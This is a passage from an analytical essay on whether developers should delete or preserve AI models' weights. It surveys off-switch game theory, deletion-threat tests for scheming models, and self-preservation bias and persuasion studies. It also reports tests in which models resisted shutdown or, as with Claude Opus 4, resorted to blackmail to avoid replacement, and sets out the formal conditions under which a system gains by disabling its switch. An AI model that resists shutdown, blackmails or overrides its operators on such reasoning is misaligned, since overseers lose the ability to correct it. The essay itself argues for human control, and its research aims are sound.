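Assadi puts the chance that the next big increase in model size will produce schemers at 10%. He thinks a schemer would try to escape 55% of the time and any other model 5% of the time. After an escape attempt, the chance that the model is a schemer would be

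> (0.1 × 0.55) / (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 55%

Accepting deletion would be weaker evidence. Assadi thinks schemers would accept 30% of the time and other models 90% of the time, so acceptance would only raise the chance that a model is not a schemer from 90% to about 96%.

Assadi considers several reasons why a schemer might accept deletion. It might not believe the threat. The experimenters could make the threat credible by signing a contract to pay a third party, say, $10 billion if they failed to delete a model that accepted. The schemer might also sacrifice itself so that developers go on building similar models with similar aims. This makes sense for a model whose goal is more paperclips in the world, no matter who makes them, but not for one whose goal is a high reward for itself. The model would also have to expect its successors to share its aims, which it might not if those aims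 depend on accidents of training. Or it might hope that future AIs would reward its sacrifice, although Assadi notes that future humans might equally want to reward a confession.

An honest model might also try to escape because it was imitating an AI from science fiction. Assadi thinks this is probably the most important problem to fix, and the arithmetic supports this. If every schemer tried to escape, an attempt would raise the chance that the model was scheming to 69% instead of 55%. If researchers instead reduced the false alarm rate from 5% to 1%, an attempt would raise that chance to 86%. To do this, they could look for the training texts that most influenced the attempt and discount the attempt if those texts were stories about rebellious computers.

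On Assadi's figures, about 84% of models would accept deletion in this test. The experimenters would then have to destroy a model that had done nothing wrong, and lose whatever else they could have learned from it. Assadi allows for some study beforehand, and takes seriously the possibility that the test would be unfair to the models. Experimenters could instead copy a model partway through training, alter the copy slightly, finish training both and threaten only one. That would save most of the knowledge, but it would also give a schemer more reason to accept deletion, because a very similar model would survive.

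The test also conflicts with a public promise to preserve models. Anthropic could still delete a model trained purely for the experiment, which its promise does not cover, but the model might have read about the promise and doubt the threat of deletion. A model that expects to be caught has little to gain by trying to escape, so the reward for confessing may matter more than the threat. If so, developers could offer the reward without deleting anything, which is close to what MakoYass proposes.

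### What models say when they face replacement

The cheap-talk argument assumes that systems want to survive, and some models act as if they do in tests. Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models describes test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it, and its instructions were to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. It resorted to blackmail in a version that left it no other way to avoid replacement.

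These tests were designed to put the model under pressure, and Anthropic did not think they reflected its behaviour in ordinary use. In a real interview before its retirement, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was largely neutral about being retired. It asked Anthropic to standardise such interviews and to give more support to users attached to a model. If a company knew that a system was indifferent to deletion, it could take the system's claims more seriously, but a system that wanted to survive could pretend to be indifferent.

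In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons models give. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company must choose between the AI system it uses and a candidate with better average test scores. They gave a model each scenario twice, telling it once that it was the current system and once that it was the candidate. The scores were the same both times, so a consistent model should have made the same choice. The researchers counted how often the model recommended keeping the current system when told it was that system, but replacing that system when told it was the candidate.

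| Model | Share of scenarios in which it favoured itself in both roles |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast (non-reasoning) | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |

The share was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. When a biased model was the current system, it often cited integration risks or switching costs that the scenario never mentioned, but when it was the candidate, it dismissed the same costs as negligible. The bias was strongest when the candidate was less than two percentage points better, which left the most room for argument. It persisted when the current system was known to write malicious code more often than the candidate.

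Some of this may be role-play. A model told that it is the current system may argue for that system as a lawyer would, without any drive to survive. Models acting as neutral judges also often preferred to keep the current system when the gap was small, so worries about switching costs are not always an excuse. Either way, if a model produces a certain argument whenever it faces replacement, readers can't use that argument to judge whether replacing it is a mistake.

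Claude Sonnet 4.5's low score is also mixed news. In a separate test with real benchmark results, it accepted replacement by nearly every rival, including some that scored worse. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that it may defer too readily. Such a model might agree to its own deletion even if it held something valuable.

### How persuasive a plea could be

In theory, a listener who knows that a plea is cheap talk will ignore it, but real people may find this hard. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. On British political issues, elite debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control conversation, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had helped to choose the issues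 and spent about eight hours preparing. When professional fundraisers and an AI model tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to charity, the fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence.

Most of the advantage seems to come from how much the models write. An AI reply averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the models did no better than debaters who had been coached using the AI that beat them. The number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and listeners could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

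When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable.

No model in these experiments argued for its own survival. The listeners were paid volunteers, the models had instructions to persuade them, and the stakes were low. Engineers deciding whether to delete a model should be harder to persuade, and the AI's advantage over humans was somewhat smaller with people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0). But the advantage did not disappear, so experience is not enough protection.

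### Weighing a plea

A company can get some use from a plea by testing the claims in it. If a system says it understands a fault in a reactor, engineers can ask it to predict sensor readings it has not seen. People who have not read the plea should score the predictions. In the worked example, the plea alone is worth nothing, but if it leads to a perfect test of the system's knowledge, that test is worth 8 before subtracting its cost.

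The persuasion results suggest asking for a short written statement instead of holding a long conversation. A short statement has fewer claims to check and removes most of the advantage the models had over people. The company can also try the role reversal Migliarini and colleagues used. It can give the system the same facts about a different model, ask whether that model is worth keeping, and see whether the system's reasons change.

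The harm a persuasive plea can do depends on what the system requests. If the system persuades staff to keep its file in a secure archive, they take on the storage cost and the risk of theft, but they can reconsider in six months, when the effect of the conversation has probably faded. If it persuades them to connect it to the internet, they may not be able to undo the result. Requests that may be impossible to reverse need much stronger evidence than a request to stay in storage.

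The company should be just as careful with a system that agrees to be deleted. Its agreement may come from training in deference rather than from knowledge of what its weights contain. Before deleting the weights, the company should run any test it would have run if the system had said nothing.

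## Whether the argument lets a system resist shutdown

A company may have good reason to keep an AI system for what it knows, but that does not entitle the system to keep itself running against the company's wishes. Suppose an engineer is the only person who understands an old power station. Her employer would be foolish to dismiss her, but if it does, she has no right to lock herself in the control room. The employer has to weigh her knowledge against other considerations, and she may know nothing about some of them.

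A shutdown normally leaves a system's files intact, so the informational argument gives the system a serious reason to object only when people are about to delete the last copy.

Even if a system wants what its operators want, it might recognize that they are about to make a mistake. This raises the question of whether it should ever override them.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied this question in *The Off-Switch Game*, using a simple game between a person and a robot. The robot has a plan, and the person has a switch that turns the robot off. The robot moves first. It can carry out its plan, disabling the switch if necessary, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either presses the switch or lets it go ahead.

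Let U be the value of the plan to the person, where switching the robot off has a value of 0. The person and the robot get the same payoff, because the robot's only goal is to do what is good for her.

| Robot's choice | She presses the switch | She lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for her decision | 0 | U |
| Go ahead regardless | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

She knows U but cannot write it down for the robot, which has only probabilities for the values it might take. If she is rational, she lets the plan go ahead when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Without her, the robot has to choose between going ahead and switching itself off on its present beliefs, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The gain from waiting is

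> E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot that aims to benefit a human but is unsure whether its planned action would do so. The human knows, and she lets the robot proceed if the action would benefit her and switches it off otherwise. The robot's expected gain from letting her decide, rather than choosing for itself, is the value of perfect information for that choice. Free information cannot lower the robot's expected payoff, so it never gains by disabling the switch.

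For example, suppose a robot is partway through a laboratory experiment. It estimates an 80% chance that the experiment is sound, in which case continuing is worth 10, and a 20% chance that the experiment is contaminating other samples, in which case continuing is worth −20. Continuing regardless has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot instead waits for someone who knows whether the experiment is sound, she will let it continue if it is and stop it if it isn't. Stopping is worth 0, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, and her judgement is worth 8 − 4 = 4 to the robot.

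The result depends on her pressing the switch for a reason. If she pressed it 20% of the time whatever the experiment was doing, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and the robot would do better to continue without waiting, because a random shutdown carries no information about its plan.

### People who make mistakes

Real people sometimes stop a good plan or allow a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

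Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of waiting for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. They treat a person who errs as a rational person who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for her. To find the value of waiting, the robot adds up the good plans she allows and the bad plans she allows by mistake. If she errs with probability e in either case, waiting in the laboratory example is worth

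> 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if e is below one third. The limit gets much stricter as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the experiment is sound | Value of continuing regardless | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate above which the robot would override her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
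| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is 99% sure of itself would override anyone who is wrong more than one time in fifty, which probably includes most people making difficult decisions. This is a problem for the informational argument because a system that believes it holds uniquely valuable knowledge will tend to be confident that it should keep running.

The robot has a reason to override the person only if she stops too many good experiments. If she made no other mistakes, it would override her once she stopped more than half of them. If her only mistake is allowing bad experiments, waiting for her decision is never worse than continuing regardless, because at worst she allows everything.

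In these figures, a mistaken shutdown is also final. But the laboratory might keep the robot's files and samples, and someone might eventually notice the mistake and restart a sound experiment, recovering 9 of the 10. A mistaken shutdown would then lose 1, and waiting would be worth 8 − 4.8e, which is better than continuing regardless as long as e is below 83%. Preservation therefore makes it easier for a system to accept shutdown, because people can correct their mistakes.

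### A system that is wrong about its goals

In the off-switch game, the robot is uncertain about what the person wants, but the possibilities it considers include the correct one. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if a programmer has made an error in the system's reward function, the formula it uses to score outcomes.

In one of Carey's examples, a system can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A person knows which value the risky path has and can tell the system what to do. But there is a 10% chance that a sign error in the system's reward function makes it score the −50 outcome as +54. A system with this error prefers the risky path in both cases, so nothing the person tells it about the odds can change its choice. Her instruction to shut down has no value to it, just as a test has no value to a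 company that will make the same choice whatever the result.

The system is faulty in 10% of cases, and in half of those it causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The other 95% of cases are worth at most 2 each, so they add no more than 1.9 and the average is negative. If the programmers instead hard-code the system to obey a shutdown command, the person can order the safe path and then a shutdown. A working system takes the safe path and earns 1, while a faulty one starts down the risky path and then stops, earning 0, so the average payoff is 0.9.

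This fix fails if the system can find a route that avoids the point where the command works. Carey tried adding a large reward for shutting down, but that makes even a working system shut down and achieve nothing. He also tried giving the system a reward equal to what it would have received by continuing. That worked if avoiding the switch slightly reduced the system's reward, but failed if avoiding it brought a small gain, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts.

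A system that people keep for its knowledge could plausibly have an error of this kind. If training has taught it to value its own findings at ten times their worth to anyone else, it will regard nearly every shutdown as a mistake, perhaps sincerely. Carey points out that a shutdown mechanism is there for cases in which the developers' other precautions have failed. It should therefore not depend on the system having the right values.

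### A system that sees what people cannot

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a system can do better by sometimes acting without permission, even if the person is perfectly rational and wants the same thing as the system.

In their main example, an assistant has some code that will delete files from a person's computer. The code is equally likely to be legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. The computer is equally likely to be running version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

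| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average, so the overall average is 1. The best policy is to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. The person can then infer that any code she is asked about is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which raises the average to 7/4.

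Giving the person more information can even make the assistant ask less. In a second example, there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, she can identify version 1.0, where type B code does the most damage. But if the assistant asks about both types, she can't tell which one she is being asked about, so blocking type B code there also blocks type A. The assistant should therefore run type A code without asking and ask only about type B, which raises the average payoff to 4/3.

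In both examples the assistant acts alone because it cannot tell the person what it knows. If it could say "legacy" or "modern", she could approve the code exactly when it suits her computer, and the average in the first example would rise from 7/4 to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a system able to communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. Partial communication is less reliable, and they construct cases in which adding one message to those the system can send changes its best policy from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

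These results give a system that knows something important a good reason to explain it before people decide whether to shut the system down. They support the system acting alone only if it cannot explain what it knows and its goals are the same as those people's goals. People cannot easily confirm that the goals are the same, especially since a system that wants to survive has a reason to exaggerate what it knows.

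### A system devoted to knowledge

*Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026) comes closest to allowing a system to resist shutdown for the sake of knowledge. Mao mainly argues, however, that self-preservation is a root cause of dangerous behaviour in AI systems, and that developers should build systems that place no value on their own existence.

The definition compares two states of the world, s and s′, that are identical except that the system is running in one and not in the other. If U is the value the system assigns to a state and G is how far that state achieves its goal, the system is "existentially indifferent" if, for every such pair,

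> U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′)

The system therefore values running exactly as much as running helps its goal. When it is unsure how much running helps, it must judge that question by the same standards as any other, without favouring itself.

Mao imagines a system that has spent five years working to preserve and expand human knowledge. It tells people about its limitations and supports a successor that would do the job better. But if a shutdown is "epistemically unjustified", the system may resist, because continuing to run would serve its goal better.

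Mao does not define "epistemically unjustified" in this scenario. If it means that the people ordering the shutdown have no good evidence for it, the system needs to know what evidence they have, which may include evidence of a security breach they are keeping secret. If it means that the shutdown would leave the world with less knowledge, the system has to compare itself with a successor it may never have seen. Under either definition, people may have good reasons for the shutdown that are unrelated to knowledge, such as a legal order or the cost of electricity, and a system whose only goal is knowledge would ignore those reasons.

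The permission to resist is also hard to reconcile with other parts of the paper. Mao proposes forbidding a system to treat its own existence as something it can plan around, to stop it from reasoning its way back to self-preservation. Under that constraint, a system could not reason that it should keep running to achieve its goal. Mao also says that a genuinely indifferent system with the means to prevent shutdown should not favour actions that keep it running, even if nobody has prohibited them. A system that disabled its off switch to protect an archive would not meet this standard. The conflict mostly disappears if "resist" means only that the system may object and present its evidence.

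Without the constraint, indifference to survival does little to prevent resistance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can affect the chance that someone presses its shutdown button. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one. A system devoted to knowledge will usually have that preference, since it can learn more while running. One of the assumptions is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only what happens as a result, so developers could try to build a system that does care about tampering.

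By Mao's definition, a system that cared only about knowledge should consider a month in storage no worse than losing a month's work. Permanent deletion could set back its goal far more, so it would have the most reason to resist when people were about to destroy the last copy.

### Allowing a pause but preventing destruction

A mathematical result supports the same distinction for a different reason. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose that AI systems should aim to increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. They measure this power in bits. Someone who can reliably achieve any one of k goals has log₂ k bits, so doubling k adds one bit.

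The paper then considers a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. A person has y bits of power while the robot helps her and only x bits when it does not. Each working button adds one bit, because it gives her another choice. At every step, the robot expects her to use a working pause button with probability p and a working destroy button with probability q, where p + q is less than 1.

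Enabling the pause button is worthwhile roughly when p × (y − x) is less than 1, because the expected loss of help is then smaller than the one bit gained. Heitzig and Potham simulate a case in which the robot's help raises her power from 90 to 100 bits and the robot discounts the future by 1% per step. The robot enables the pause button as long as p is below about 1 in 11. It disables the destroy button unless q is very small, because destruction permanently ends its help. When p is 5%, the limit for q is about 1 in 1,000 by their approximation.

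Heitzig and Potham claim this pattern only for "most parameter combinations". If the chance of destruction is small enough, the robot leaves both buttons working. If p is close to 1 and the robot's help is worth more than one bit, it disables both. The equations for the value of each policy are exact, but Heitzig and Potham use approximations and a simulation to work out which policy has the highest value.

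The robot in this result protects the help it gives people, which may or may not include its knowledge. If its knowledge made it more useful, it would also be less willing to be paused. Raising the value of its help from 10 bits to 50 would lower the limit on p from roughly 10% to 2%. A system that considered itself irreplaceable might therefore refuse even a pause.

Two of the model's assumptions make destruction look worse than it often is. One is that the robot expects the person to press the buttons with fixed probabilities, whether or not she has a good reason, so it learns nothing about its own faults from a press. This is the lightning case from the off-switch game, in which deferring has no value. The other is that nobody can replace the robot after destroying it. If people could build an equally helpful one within a month, destroying it would harm them about as much as pausing it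 for a month. To make people less dependent on the robot, Heitzig and Potham suggest having it assume a small chance that it will turn into a system that acts at random or reduces people's power. They do not think it clear that refusing destruction is undesirable, since the robot refuses only when this increases human power by their measure. But that is reassuring only if the robot measures human power correctly, and people might want to destroy it because it doesn't.

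### Whether a system can tell that it is irreplaceable

To judge that its knowledge is irreplaceable, a system has to establish what it knows and what is available elsewhere, and both are hard to establish. A model may be unable to report information its weights contain, and it may also report false information as knowledge. Its information about the rest of the world comes mainly from training data that stop at some date and from whatever people have shown it since. It may have no information about a similar model trained by another company, or about a second copy of its own weights in another data centre.

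A system may lack facts that its operators can usually find out more easily. It might mistakenly think it is the last copy, which is fairly harmless, or, more seriously, not know that someone has stolen its access codes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knew exactly what a person wanted could choose a course she knew to be disastrous, because it lacked some fact that she had.

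Honest systems would also make many mistakes if irreplaceable knowledge were rare. Suppose 10% of systems facing deletion have such knowledge, and each system judges its own case correctly 90% of the time. Out of 100 systems, 9 would rightly believe their knowledge was irreplaceable, and another 9 would wrongly believe it. If every system acted on its belief, half of those resisting deletion would have only knowledge that people could get elsewhere.

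A system could be right that deleting it would destroy valuable knowledge. For example, it might have controlled an experimental reactor whose sensor data nobody kept. It could offer the operators predictions to check and ask them to keep a copy of its weights. If they refused and deleted it, that knowledge might be lost, which is a real drawback of forbidding systems to resist. But a rule that let this system resist would also let systems resist when they were wrong about the value of their knowledge, and a system with other motives could use the same excuse.

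People can reduce this drawback without letting systems decide for themselves. Thorstad points out that the right response to a shutdown request can depend on the circumstances, and the toddler in the car is a clear case. A company could likewise require two signatures and a 30-day wait before deletion, and build its systems to reject any deletion command that does not meet those conditions. A system that rejected such a command would be following its operators' rule, and they could still pause it immediately.

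### Shutdown resistance in tests

Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments. Thorstad considers a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) the most comprehensive. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the researchers told each model that the next use of the command would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

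Instructions to comply made a large difference, as Thorstad's figures show:

| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown requests | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if this interrupts the task | Not given | Not given | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | Not given | Not given | 2% |

Mao describes what appear to be the same experiments, by Palisade Research, and gives resistance rates of up to 97% even when the systems were explicitly told not to interfere. That does not match Thorstad's account, so the exact rates are uncertain. Mao also cites a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues, who put sixteen models through workplace scenarios like those in Anthropic's own tests. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of the runs in which it had no ethical way to prevent the shutdown.

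Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations but doubts that this is good evidence of a future catastrophe. The evidence comes from a single maths task that involved no serious harm, and most of the resistance that persisted despite clear instructions came from one model. Researchers at Google DeepMind also eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining that they could comply by running the command again. Telling the models that they were about to be replaced by a more capable system had the same effect, though it should have increased resistance if they were trying to survive. They seem more likely to have been trying to finish their task and to have misunderstood which instruction took priority.

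This is reassuring about the models' motives but less so about shutdown itself. Clear instructions helped because the researchers had already seen the problem and could rewrite the prompt, whereas an operator dealing with an unexpected fault may not get a second attempt. The maths experiment also used models from 2025, and developers have since released more capable ones. The tested models had no rare knowledge to protect, yet an ordinary instruction to finish some maths problems led three of them to avoid shutdown. An instruction to preserve human knowledge could have the same effect unless the developer makes clear that it does not override a request to stop.

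## When the risk of keeping a system outweighs what it could teach

When Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve its models' weights, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom agreed there was a considerable case for keeping them but thought the promise was a mistake. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, but he considers these tests unreliable, partly because a capable enough model could deliberately do badly on them. People have also kept finding new capabilities in models for months after release.

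Haggstrom asks what Anthropic should do if a Claude model that has been in use for some time turns out to be extremely dangerous, for example because it can help someone build biological weapons. The company would have to shut the model down at once and then decide whether to keep its weights. If it kept them, an outsider might steal them, or the model or one of its "cousins" might copy them to computers outside the company's control. Haggstrom thinks keeping them could be unacceptably reckless, in which case Anthropic ought to break its promise to preserve them. Since he finds this situation plausible, he concludes that the company should not have made the promise.

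One reader replied that the company could store such weights offline and isolated, as governments store smallpox, so that researchers could still study how the model became dangerous. He answered that this might well make sense in some circumstances. People would have to weigh what they could learn against the chance that someone would steal, decrypt and use the model, and an earlier promise should not distort that judgement.

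Anthropic's later exception for "extreme cases" partly addresses the objection, though it is unclear whether a dangerous model would qualify. A broad exception would also make the promise less reassuring to models that might otherwise resist replacement, because the exception would apply to the models most likely to resist. Haggstrom would not mind losing that benefit, because he thinks that if people have to choose a policy to avoid provoking an AI, they should never have deployed it.

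### Irreversible harm on both sides

Irreversibility alone does not determine whether to keep a system. Quasi-option value is a reason to keep it because deletion cannot be undone, but neither can a catastrophe caused by a stolen copy.

In the worked example, the prospect of a perfect test makes keeping the old system worth $7 million after storage costs. Dividing that by the possible loss gives the break-even risk:

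| Loss if keeping the system leads to disaster | Break-even risk | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.7% | 1 in 143 |
| $10 billion | 0.07% | 1 in 1,430 |
| $100 billion | 0.007% | 1 in 14,300 |
| $1 trillion | 0.0007% | 1 in 143,000 |

A security team might be able to defend a risk estimate of 1 in 143. It is hard to see how anyone could tell a risk of 1 in 143,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. But with $1 trillion at stake, a risk of 1 in 10,000 would turn the $7 million gain into a net expected loss of $93 million.

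The risk of keeping a model's weights is the chance of a disaster that deleting them would have prevented. For that to happen, someone has to steal the weights, do great harm with them, and have had no other way of doing it. If the chances of these are 1%, 5% and 50%, each given the ones before, the overall risk is 0.025%. The expected loss is then $250,000 if the disaster would cost $1 billion, and $250 million if it would cost $1 trillion.

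The risk from theft usually falls with time, because freely available models catch up and leave a thief with little to gain. A dangerous model may therefore be riskier to keep in its first year than in its fifth, although by then similarly dangerous models may be widely available.

The $7 million is also the wrong figure if people could learn from the model how to prevent the kind of disaster it might cause. Suppose studying it would lower the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 1 in 5,000. That is worth $200 million, which exceeds the $100 million expected loss from a 1 in 10,000 chance that keeping it causes such a disaster. Because the loss is the same size in both cases, only the probabilities matter. Storage costs aside, keeping the model is worthwhile if studying it lowers the chance of disaster more than storing it raises that chance.

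### How well developers can protect weights

Developers disclose little about how they protect their weights, so outsiders have to judge that security mostly from incidents. In 2023, Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the files online. Because Meta had already given out copies, the leak is weak evidence of how well a company can protect weights it doesn't share.

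The incidents of summer 2026, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into real organisations' systems during tests, are more worrying. Both developers had believed their models were contained, although neither incident was a theft of weights.

These incidents involved running models. A model cannot plan an escape while nobody is running it, so shutting it down removes that risk until researchers start it again. Outsiders, dishonest employees and other AI systems could still take its archived file.

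Deletion may also remove less of the risk than it seems to. Pastis (2023), in *A.I.'s un-learning problem*, quotes the AI expert Lance Elliot as saying that other digital copies of a deleted model probably exist and that people can easily reinstate them. Suppose an old system is worth $7 million to a company, and the risk of a billion-dollar theft is 0.8% if the company keeps it. The expected loss is $8 million, so the company should delete the system if doing so would eliminate the risk. But if forgotten backups would leave a risk of 0.2%, deletion prevents only $6 million of expected loss, and the company should keep the system and look for the backups.

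### The smallpox stocks

Governments have argued for decades about whether to keep variola, the virus that causes smallpox, for what it could teach. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century, according to *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026). The last natural case was in 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Laboratories then destroyed their samples or gave them up. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* reports that 75 laboratories held the virus in 1975 and only two did by 1984. Those two were the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and a Russian institute in Moscow, whose collection later moved to Vector, a centre in Siberia.

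*Research with variola virus after smallpox eradication* (Moss and Smith, 2021) describes how the world nearly destroyed its remaining stocks of the virus. An expert committee recommended destroying them in 1994, and the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, agreed in 1996.

| Year | What the World Health Assembly decided |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Destroy the stocks in June 1999, after three more years for essential research |
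| 1999 | Keep them temporarily, because the research was unfinished |
| 2002 | Keep them temporarily, and propose a new date once research results allow a consensus |
| 2011 | Reaffirm that the stocks should be destroyed, without setting a date |
| 2024 | Continue to keep them, with a review in 2029 or sooner |

The resolution in WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) required the research to be "time-limited". The latest decision, described on WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* page, came 25 years after the original deadline. Moss and Smith report that, as of 2021, the Assembly had never revoked its 1996 recommendation.

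### What the virus was still needed for

Fewer kinds of research now need live smallpox virus. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that at a meeting in 2018, most of WHO's advisers thought that developing safer vaccines did not require live virus, beyond the studies already approved. They disagreed about whether developing diagnostic tests did. Most thought that developing antiviral drugs still required it, and they particularly wanted a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat, which US regulators had approved that July.

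By 2021, regulators had approved such a drug, Tembexa, but the research continued. WHO's *Progress reports* (2025) records that the advisers recommended developing more antivirals at a meeting in late 2024. They had a reason, since early data showed resistance to tecovirimat in rare cases where patients needed prolonged treatment. But there will always be some reason to want another drug, so a deadline that depends on finishing the research may never arrive.

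The two laboratories that hold the virus also propose the research that requires it. The People's Health Movement complained in its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* that the number of active projects was rising even though a 2011 review had effectively found the programme close to completion.

Asher reports that an independent review commissioned by WHO in 2010 concluded that the smallpox stocks served no essential public health purpose. In *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major*, Lane (2011) argues for destroying them, partly on political grounds. Hostile states might use the American and Russian stocks to justify their own weapons programmes, and if the official stocks were gone, everyone would know that any new case was deliberate. The second argument is doubtful because an accident with forgotten vials could also start an outbreak. In 2014, staff at a US government facility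 found 16 old vials, six of which contained live smallpox virus.

Lane also lists medical questions that the stocks may never answer, such as why smallpox killed so many pregnant women. Doctors would need patients to study, because even the best animal experiments do not fully reproduce the human disease. Stored AI systems have the same limitation for questions about how people used them.

On the other side, Weinstein's *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?* (2011) argues that variola alters the human immune response in ways scientists are only beginning to understand, and that studying these effects might require the intact virus. Lane and Weinstein both believe that a modern laboratory could recreate smallpox. For Lane, this may make destruction scientifically pointless, so the moral and political reasons decide the matter, while Weinstein sees it as a reason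 to keep studying the virus. If laboratories can recreate the virus, destroying the stocks loses less knowledge but also provides less safety.

The best evidence for keeping the smallpox stocks came from mpox, a related disease. At a meeting in January 2024, a WHO official recalled that in 2019 people had generally regarded this family of viruses as no threat and had pressed the organisation to cut back its work on them. From 2022 to 2024, mpox caused 124,753 confirmed cases and 272 deaths in 128 countries. Member states have since agreed that research on smallpox virus helped in the response. Quasi-option value is meant to include benefits like this, since nobody planned the research around an mpox outbreak. It is less clear how much of the benefit required live smallpox virus, as opposed to vaccines and drugs that already existed.

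Governments still disagree about destroying the virus stocks. According to WHO's *Provisional summary record of the eleventh meeting* (2024), the United States wants to destroy them only when the world is well prepared for an outbreak and no longer needs them for research. Thailand wanted them destroyed. Until then, it wanted developing countries to get the resulting vaccines and drugs cheaply, paid for by the governments that favour keeping the virus. Thailand's proposal addresses a problem that the break-even formula hides, which is that the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit.

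WHO inspects both laboratories every two years. WHO (2026) reports that its latest visit to Atlanta found nothing that needed immediate correction. No escape from either site is publicly known, although smallpox from a university laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed a woman in 1978. But two sites over 42 years give only 84 site-years, and by a standard statistical rule, no escapes in that time is still compatible with an annual risk of about 3.6% per site. A clean record cannot show that a risk is as low as 1 in 143,000, so anyone who claims that for these laboratories or for an AI archive would have to rely on an analysis of the safeguards.

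### Where the comparison with smallpox fails

Scientists could destroy the virus and keep most of what they need, because they have sequenced its genome. Moss and Smith count about 50 sequenced samples, all in public databases, and researchers have used the sequences to develop diagnostic tests. Developers could not delete a model and still keep a complete record of its weights, because that record would be another copy of the model.

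A thief can copy a model's weights perfectly and leave the original in place, so the developer may not notice. A thief could also multiply a stolen virus, but that takes a laboratory and skill. Running a stolen large language model takes only suitable chips, which the thief can rent.

A developer can, however, encrypt a system's weights. Unlike a stolen vial of smallpox, which is dangerous immediately, a stolen copy of the encrypted weights is useless without the key.

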